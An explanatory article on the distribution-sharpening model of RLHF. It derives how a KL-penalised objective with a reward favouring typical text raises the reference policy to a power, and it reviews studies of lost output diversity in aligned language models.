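# The distribution-sharpening model of RLHF

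## How preference training changes a model's distribution of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. AI companies use it and similar methods to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. The assistant's answers are usually better than the original predictor's, but also less varied. The distribution-sharpening model is a mathematical account of this loss of variety, which it attributes to raters' preference for typical text.

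*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out this account, illustrates the loss of variety with a prompt that asks for a joke about coffee. An aligned model (one that has been through preference training) gave the same joke all five times it was asked: the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In a blog post about the paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues added that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all gave an identical coffee joke.

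The pattern had appeared by 2023, when researchers asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times and collected 1,008 jokes, of which 917 were versions of the same 25 (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). It has persisted since. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of how alike two texts are. Over that time, answers from the same model became significantly more alike on 17 measures and significantly less alike on five, with no significant change on the other three.

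A base model, meaning a text predictor that has only been pretrained, gives much more varied answers than the same model after instruction and preference training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares these two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten sampled answers to each. After grouping answers that shared much of their wording, the researchers counted 9.26 groups per question for the base version and 3.58 for the trained version. All ten answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions for the trained version, compared with 1% for the base version.

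### The claim in one formula

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a completion, a whole answer to that prompt. The sharpening model is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The aligned policy $\pi^*$, on the left, is the distribution over completions after preference training. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution that training starts from. True utility, $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, measures how good a completion is apart from how typical it is. The typicality weight $\alpha$ is how much the raters' reward rises with typicality when true utility stays fixed. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference policy. The sign $\propto$ means that dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all completions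 gives the probabilities.

An answer's probability after training depends on the exponential factor, which favours good answers, and the power factor, which favours answers that were already probable, whether or not they are any better. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference policy makes the first twice as probable as the second. With an exponent $\gamma$ of 2, the first becomes four times as probable. A testable prediction of the sharpening model is that if raters had no preference for typical text, $\alpha$ would be zero, $\gamma$ would be 1, and preference training would not change the odds between the two jokes.

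When completions have equal true utility (a tied set), the exponential factor is the same for each and cancels, leaving a pure power distribution, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\gamma}$. Picking a random number is close to such a case. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10, where all eleven answers are equally good. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, with a mild peak at 7. The aligned versions gave 7 far more often, so the peak grew without moving, as a power distribution requires. But this kind of sharpening can also occur without human preference data. One of the four aligned versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, and it also favored 7, though less than the other three did.

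### Completions and their probabilities

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole completion is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

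These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. A completion with a log-probability of −20 nats has a probability of about two in a billion. In this account, a completion's typicality is its log-probability under the base model. Logarithms also make the sharpening formula easier to read. On a tied set, a gap of three nats between two completions becomes $3\gamma$ nats.

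The formula applies to exact strings, so it treats two wordings of the coffee joke as different completions, although most people would call them the same joke.

### The stages of post-training

Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the unfinished prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model with full post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

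Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts with good answers. It uses the same next-token prediction as in pretraining and picks up the question-and-answer format. People, or now often other models, then create preference data by choosing the better of two completions to the same prompt. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used around 10,000 examples for SFT and 33,000 prompts with comparisons for preference training. The later Tülu 3 used about a million of each.

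A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is a language model with an added output that gives a single number $r(x,y)$, and its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\Delta$ is the lead of $y_1$ in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, so any systematic preference among raters becomes part of $r$. If they tend to pick the more familiar of two equally good jokes, familiarity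 raises the reward, which is how $\alpha$ enters the system.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model generates completions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards high scores. The quantity it tries to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

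Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $\pi$ is the policy in training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over completions that $\pi$ itself generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ makes its own answers more probable than the reference policy does. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less the reward influences it. Training needs this penalty because, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes, language models trained without it often drift into nonsense that scores well. The objective has an exact solution, which becomes the sharpening formula when the reward includes a term for typicality.

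Many developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs with a classification loss. DPO aims at the same optimum as training with a reward model, so the formula is meant to cover it too. Recent pipelines often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Raters' preferences don't directly affect these rewards, and some developers drop the KL penalty at this stage, which makes $\beta$ zero and leaves $\gamma$ undefined.

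In most pipelines the reference policy is the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which may already have lost much of its variety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model with SFT alone, and they contain five different jokes. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models read as paraphrases of one another even before preference training. An exponent relative to the SFT model cannot account for variety already missing from that model.

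### Measuring variety

The entropy of a distribution is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. It is zero when one outcome is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely, so $e^{H}$ is an effective number of outcomes. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and recorded what each compared time to. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 1.86, lower than if the answers had been split evenly between two, although a few rarer images also appeared.

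Researchers cannot sum over every possible completion, so they estimate the entropy of whole answers by sampling completions and sorting them into groups. The estimate depends on how finely they sort.

Temperature is a sampling setting $T$ that raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. The exponent $\gamma$ works similarly, but it applies to whole completions instead of one token at a time, so the two do not always give the same distribution.

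The usual measure of variety sidesteps probabilities altogether. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meaning point in similar directions. For $n$ answers to one prompt with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, embedding diversity is

$$1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

that is, one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Identical answers score 0. Zhang and colleagues report this number as a percentage, after setting any negative similarity to zero.

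*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between one model's answers to the same prompt, across 23 models and 13 languages, compared with 0.657 between human answers to the same prompts. Embedding diversity, which is one minus similarity, was therefore 0.143 for the models and 0.343 for people. One model's answers would be expected to vary less than those of many people, but answers from different models were also more similar to each other than answers from different people.

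Two answers can have high embedding similarity without repeating the same ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that had plainly different ideas, because the answers shared a topic and a format. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.417 with human judgements of whether two answers meant the same, while matching the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606. Embedding diversity is therefore safest for comparing two models on the same prompts with the same embedding model, and is weak as an absolute measure.

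People can recognize similarities between different models' stories without using embeddings. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) gave readers a story by one model and two others to compare with it, one by a person and one by a different model. Asked which was closer in narrative to the first, readers picked the model's story 91.1% of the time.

### What output collapse is not

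Output collapse is the observed loss of variety in a model's answers after post-training. Much of the literature calls it mode collapse, which is easy to confuse with "model collapse", the effect of training models on text that earlier models generated. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) summarises earlier work on model collapse as finding that the rare parts of the distribution gradually disappear. One round of preference training on text written entirely by humans would be enough to cause sharpening.

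The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that ChatGPT's output is now all over the internet and in other developers' training data, so even models trained without RLHF imitate its narrowness. A base model trained on such text may not reflect how varied human writing is.

A loss of variety can also be confused with the removal of bad answers, which is the purpose of post-training. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. A base model's variety also includes a lot of rambling. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares two versions of Llama-3-8B and reports that the base version has 3.15 times as much diversity, while the aligned version has a quality score 5.95 times as high.

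Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers. They drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of the Olmo 3 model and measured embedding diversity first over all the answers, then over only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83.4% of the loss in diversity remained among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64% on mathematics and under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so nearly all the diversity lost on HumanEval was among incorrect answers.

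The exponential factor in the sharpening formula removes bad answers even when $\gamma$ equals 1. A drop in entropy or embedding diversity is therefore evidence for $\gamma$ above 1 only if answer quality is held fixed. The Qwen3 comparison did not hold quality fixed. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, and its count of groups included both correct and incorrect answers.

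### Questions for anyone applying the model

Someone who wants to use the formula on a particular model and task has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which distribution is the reference policy, the base model or the model after SFT? An exponent relative to one is not an exponent relative to the other.
2. Did training actually combine a preference reward with a KL penalty, and how large was $\beta$?
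3. Which completions are about equally good? The pure power law holds only on a tied set.
4. How large is $\gamma$, and how much narrowing would an exponent of that size produce?
5. Do the aligned model's own log-probabilities follow those of the reference policy with slope $\gamma$?
6. Could the fine-tuning data, the chat format or the training algorithm have caused the same narrowing with no help from the raters?
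7. Is the lost variety worth having back, and which methods recover good answers along with the rare ones?

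## Deriving the sharpening model from a reward that favours typical text

The sharpening formula comes from solving the training objective for an arbitrary reward, which is standard mathematics, and then substituting a reward that rises with typicality. Only the substitution depends on the claim that human raters favour typical text.

### The optimum for any reward

The objective is an average over prompts, and a policy that can choose a separate distribution for each prompt can maximise each term on its own. It is therefore enough to take one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. With the KL divergence written out as an average, the quantity to maximise is

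$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator gives each completion a positive weight, but these weights don't generally sum to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a distribution:

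$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The denominator is then $Z\pi^*(y)$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The choice of $\pi$ affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $J$ is largest at $\pi=\pi^*$ and nowhere else. (For any positive $t$, $\log t\le t-1$. Setting $t=\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ and averaging over $\pi$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\le 0$.)

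Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, also proves the result without calculus, using only the fact that KL is non-negative. The proof requires $Z$ to be finite, which holds if the reward has an upper bound or if there are finitely many possible completions, as in any system with a length limit. Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

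For example, suppose the reference policy gives three jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first joke has a reward of 0, the other two have a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The weights are 0.5, 0.815 and 0.544, and dividing by their sum gives 26.9%, 43.9% and 29.2%. This policy scores 0.62 on the objective. Keeping the reference policy would score 0.50, and always telling the second joke would score −0.20, because the KL penalty would exceed the reward.

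The second and third jokes are still in the ratio 3 to 2, as they were before training. For any two completions,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right),$$

so equal rewards leave the odds unchanged. The KL-penalised objective therefore doesn't sharpen anything by itself. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, make the same point about equally correct answers and illustrate it with a simulation. They divided 100 possible actions into four blocks and rewarded two of the blocks equally. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, kept both rewarded blocks for every positive $\beta$ they tried.

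Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the optimum as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the distribution before any evidence. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the distribution updated on that evidence. The smaller $\beta$ is, the stronger the evidence. Without the KL penalty there is no prior, and the best policy puts all its probability on the completions with the highest reward. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so they see the penalty as preserving the variety of the original model.

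### Adding typicality to the reward

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into three terms:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x).$$

The first is true utility. The second is typicality, which they include because psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. The third is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Since $\exp(a\log p)=p^a$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ also splits into three:

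$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}\,e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta}.$$

The noise factor is the same for every completion to a given prompt. It also appears in every term of $Z$, so it cancels. Multiplying what remains by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the sharpening model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

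The 1 in the exponent comes from the KL penalty, and the $\alpha/\beta$ from the raters' preference for typical text. In the Bayesian reading, part of the evidence is a copy of the prior, so the update counts the prior twice when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$.

The exponent depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, it is 2 when $\beta=0.5$ and 6 when $\beta=0.1$. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies $\alpha$ by ten, so $\beta$ must rise tenfold to keep the same optimum. A value of $\alpha$ therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward.

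True utility can outweigh typicality. Suppose one completion has a true utility $u$ higher than another's but is $d$ nats less typical. Its log-odds against the other are

$$\frac{u-(\alpha+\beta)\,d}{\beta}.$$

Suppose one response has a true utility $u$ higher than another but is $d$ nats less typical. Training raises its odds against the other if $u$ is greater than $\alpha d$, and makes it the more probable of the two if $u$ is greater than $(\alpha+\beta)d$. In the example with three jokes, the second has a true utility 1 higher than the first and is 0.51 nats less typical. Without a preference for typicality, the second joke became more probable than the first, at 43.9% to 26.9%. With $\alpha=1$ it would need a lead of 1.02 to do so, slightly more than it has, and the probabilities become 41.4% for the first joke, 40.5% for the second and 18.0% for the third. The ratio between the second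 and third jokes, which are equally good, goes from 3 to 2 to 9 to 4.

Another way to see the effect is to rewrite the objective. The average of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over a policy's completions equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the entropy. Up to a constant, training on the biased reward therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\mathrm{true}}]-(\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\alpha H(\pi).$$

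A preference for typical text thus has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty combined with a direct penalty on entropy.

### Tied completions and large exponents

On a tied set $S$ the utility factor cancels, leaving

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,\;y\in S)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)^{\gamma}}.$$

This determines each completion's share of the total probability of $S$. That total also depends on the completions outside $S$.

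If a completion is less probable than the most probable one in the set, the ratio of their probabilities is below one. Sharpening raises this ratio to the power $\gamma$, so it approaches zero as $\gamma$ grows. A completion that starts out 90% as probable as the top one is only about 0.5% as probable when $\gamma$ is 50. In the limit, all the probability in the set goes to the most probable completion, or is split equally if several were tied as most probable. Zhang and colleagues identify this limit with mode collapse, in which a preference for typicality breaks the tie within the set and the aligned model gives the answer that was already most probable under the reference policy.

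The exponent can grow because $\alpha$ rises or because $\beta$ falls, and the two have different effects outside the tied set. If $\alpha$ rises with $\beta$ fixed, the policy approaches the most typical completion, however low its utility. A falling $\beta$ magnifies differences in utility as well as typicality, so the policy approaches the completion with the highest total reward, $r_{\mathrm{true}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

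### Assumptions behind the formula

**The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum.** Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train models to convergence and don't always include an explicit KL penalty. They still consider the penalised objective a reasonable model, because a policy that starts at the reference and stops early usually stays close to it. But a policy partway to the optimum need not be a power of the reference policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen KL distance. When that is so, the configured $\beta$ may not predict the exponent.

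The network may also be unable to represent the optimum, $\pi^*$, with any setting of its weights, as Korbak and colleagues point out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this could cause collapse even without typicality bias, when the reward only distinguishes valid outputs from invalid ones. The ideal policy would spread its probability over all the valid outputs in the same proportions as the reference model. If the network can't represent that policy but can represent one that always gives a single valid output, a small enough $\beta$ favours the narrow policy, because any gain in validity then outweighs closeness to the reference.

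Chance in sampling can have a similar effect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation of GRPO with three correct tokens that started equally probable. Any power of a uniform distribution is still uniform, so the sharpening model predicts no change. But the policy collapsed onto one token in all five runs (the first token in three, and each of the others in one). GRPO did preserve the spread in the simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, so how close the algorithm comes to the theoretical optimum can depend on the setting.

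*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to keep these effects separate. It measures concentration by $C(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)^2$, the probability that two independent samples are identical. For a trained policy $\hat\pi$ and a target distribution $p$, such as the distribution of human answers,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)]-C(p)=\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)]-C(\pi^*)\big)+\big(C(\pi^*)-C(p)\big).$$

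The first bracket is the part due to imperfect training, and the second is due to the objective. The sharpening model describes only the second, so measuring total concentration can't confirm it.

**Reward is linear in log-probability.** If the typicality term were a nonlinear function $f(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the exponent would vary between completions. It would be $1+f'(\ell)/\beta$ near a completion with log-probability $\ell$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. If raters liked familiar text up to a point but disliked clichés, training on their ratings would sharpen the distribution among unusual answers and flatten it among very common ones.

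Taken literally, the formula predicts that training will favour short answers among equally good ones, because every extra token adds a term to a completion's log-probability that is zero or negative. Averaging the log-probability over tokens avoids this but doesn't give a power distribution. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derived the optimum for a reward equal to the model's own average log-probability, and the length of the answer appears in the exponent. For a frozen reference policy and a weight $\alpha$, the corresponding exponent is $1+\alpha/(\beta|y|)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 10, a ten-token answer has an exponent of 2 and a hundred-token answer has 1.1. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to per-token averages, so their estimates can't be used directly in their formula for whole completions.

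He and colleagues also considered a reward equal to the completion's probability, without the logarithm. Long completions all have probabilities near zero, so this reward barely distinguishes between them. The form of a typicality reward can determine how the model collapses. In training runs on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the reward used the current model's probabilities, the probability reward led to overly short answers, while the average log-probability reward led to repetitive text.

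The derivation assumes that the noise $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This is equivalent to assuming no noise at all, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, and a term shared by every answer to a prompt cancels. If the error depends on the answer, a factor $e^{\epsilon(x,y)/\beta}$ remains in the optimum. With $\beta=0.1$, overrating one joke by 0.2 adds two nats to its log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4, whether or not the joke is typical. Errors that tend to rise with typicality act like an increase in $\alpha$, even though that increase doesn't reflect the raters' preferences.

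The derivation assumes that completions in the tied set are equally good, but Zhang and colleagues note that approximate equality is enough if the differences in utility are bounded. If no two completions in the set differ in true utility by more than $\delta$, their log-odds differ from the power distribution's by at most $\delta/\beta$. Training is certain to widen the gap between two completions only if they differ in typicality by more than $\delta/\alpha$ nats. A smaller $\beta$ raises the exponent but also makes the formula less accurate when utilities are only nearly equal. With $\beta=0.1$, a utility difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.72.

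### When the anchor is a fine-tuned model

The formula also assumes that one model both measures typicality and anchors the KL penalty. Usually the anchor is the SFT model, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, while the base model, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, is the natural measure of typicality. Substituting $r=r_{\mathrm{true}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ into the general optimum then gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

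On a tied set this is a product of two distributions, and it generally isn't a power of either one. Suppose the SFT model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the base model gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, and $\alpha=\beta$. The aligned policy then gives them 19%, 62% and 19%. The second answer is now the most likely, which it wasn't under either model, whereas raising either distribution to a positive power would have kept its answers in the same order.

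The product may be more varied than the base model. If fine-tuning made the answers in a tied set equally probable, the result is $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is flatter than the base model whenever $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. A positive typicality weight therefore guarantees an exponent above 1 only when the same model serves as both the typicality measure and the anchor.

If fine-tuning had itself sharpened the base model by a power $s$ on the tied set, the aligned policy would still be a pure power, but its exponent would depend on the model it was compared with. The exponent would be $s+\alpha/\beta$ relative to the base model and $1+\alpha/(\beta s)$ relative to the SFT model. With $s=2$ and $\alpha=\beta$, the same policy would have exponents of 3 and 1.5. In the general case, the log-probabilities of the aligned policy on a tied set should depend linearly on those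 of both models, with a slope of 1 for the SFT model and $\alpha/\beta$ for the base model.

A close published parallel is *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), which penalises a policy for its distance from several reference models at once. The optimum there is also a product of powers. The exponents are the penalty weights, which sum to one, so the models combine into a weighted geometric mean. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the result as ordinary RLHF with that mean as the single reference policy. In the typicality case the exponents sum to $1+\alpha/\beta$, and the product can be written as

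$$\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}=\left(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\right)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

The distribution in brackets is a geometric mean of the two models, apart from its normalising constant. The same exponent as before now sharpens this mixture, in which the base model's share grows with $\alpha$.

### A model rewarded with its own log-probability

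The same distribution can arise without raters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, wanted to explain how a model could improve by training on its own judgements, which add no outside information. They started from the observation that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. It is easy to calculate the probability of a given completion, but finding the most probable one can be computationally very hard. Training could therefore make the model's most confident answers easier to produce.

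They call this process sharpening, and in their main example the reward is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)$, calculated by a frozen copy of the starting model. Putting it into the KL-penalised objective gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

This is the sharpening model with $\alpha=1$ and true utility set to zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the most probable completion. In this work "base" means the starting model, so the measure and the anchor are the same by construction. The starting model may already have been through SFT or RLHF.

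Two papers from 2026 connect this objective to power sampling, a method of drawing completions from a power distribution without further training. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the power distribution with exponent $1+1/\beta$ is the only optimum of the objective with this reward. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, choose the reward so as to obtain any exponent they want. Both papers write the exponent as $\alpha$. With $\gamma$ for the exponent and $\pi_\gamma$ for the power distribution, the reward that Talwar and colleagues use is $\beta(\gamma-1)\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, and the objective becomes

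$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\gamma)+\beta\log Z_\gamma,\qquad Z_\gamma=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}.$$

This is the identity from the start of the derivation with a particular reward. Because $Z_\gamma$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the KL-penalised objective $J$ is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\gamma)$. This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's samples instead of the target's. Tomihari and Sato also consider the other direction, in which a model trains on completions drawn from the power distribution. Both directions have the same optimum if the network can represent it, but otherwise they can lead to different policies.

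In self-reward training, researchers choose the typicality weight, so they know its value. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards power distributions with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 4. On the mathematics question they plotted, higher exponents produced answers that were more probable under the original model, as the formula predicts. This result supports the step from reward to distribution, but it is not evidence that human raters prefer typical text.

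The exponent changes if the reward comes from the model in training instead of a frozen copy. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) analyses a confidence reward of this kind for answers of length $L$ and obtains an exponent of $L\beta/(L\beta-1)$, valid only when $L\beta > 1$. For a reward of $\alpha\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy in training, the equivalent exponent is $\beta/(\beta-\alpha)$. When $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$, this gives 2, compared with 1.5 for a frozen copy. The exponent grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches $\beta$, and once $\alpha$ reaches $\beta$, the best policy gives a single completion every time.

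The effect strengthens over repeated rounds of training if developers use each aligned model as the reference policy for the next round, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If raters' sense of typicality matches the original model throughout, the exponent on a tied set after $n$ rounds is $1+n\alpha/\beta$. If it matches the latest model instead, perhaps because people have grown used to its style, the exponent is $(1+\alpha/\beta)^n$. With $\alpha=\beta$, three rounds give an exponent of 4 in the first case and 8 in the second.

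Repeated updates can also narrow a model without sharpening every part of its distribution. He et al. studied a reward that gives 1 to completions whose final answer matches the majority of the model's own samples, and 0 to the rest. They proved that, if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes progress, the model eventually gives only that answer. But all completions that reach the majority answer earn the same reward, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference policy.

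## What the exponent does to a distribution

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of any fruit, and the reference policy answers apple with probability 0.4, banana 0.3, cherry 0.2 and plum 0.1. All four answers are equally good, so they form a tied set. The sharpening model raises each probability to the power $\gamma$ and divides by the sum of these powers. For $\gamma=2$, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so apple's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.16/0.30, or about 0.53. The table gives the results for five exponents, with the effective number of answers ($e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy) in the last column.

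| Exponent $\gamma$ | Apple | Banana | Cherry | Plum | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 | below 0.00001 | 1.2 |

At $\gamma=5$ the model still outputs banana about one time in five, but the probability of plum has fallen from one in ten to less than one in a thousand. Sharpening nearly eliminates the rarest answers long before it reduces the output to a single answer.

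### The ratio rule

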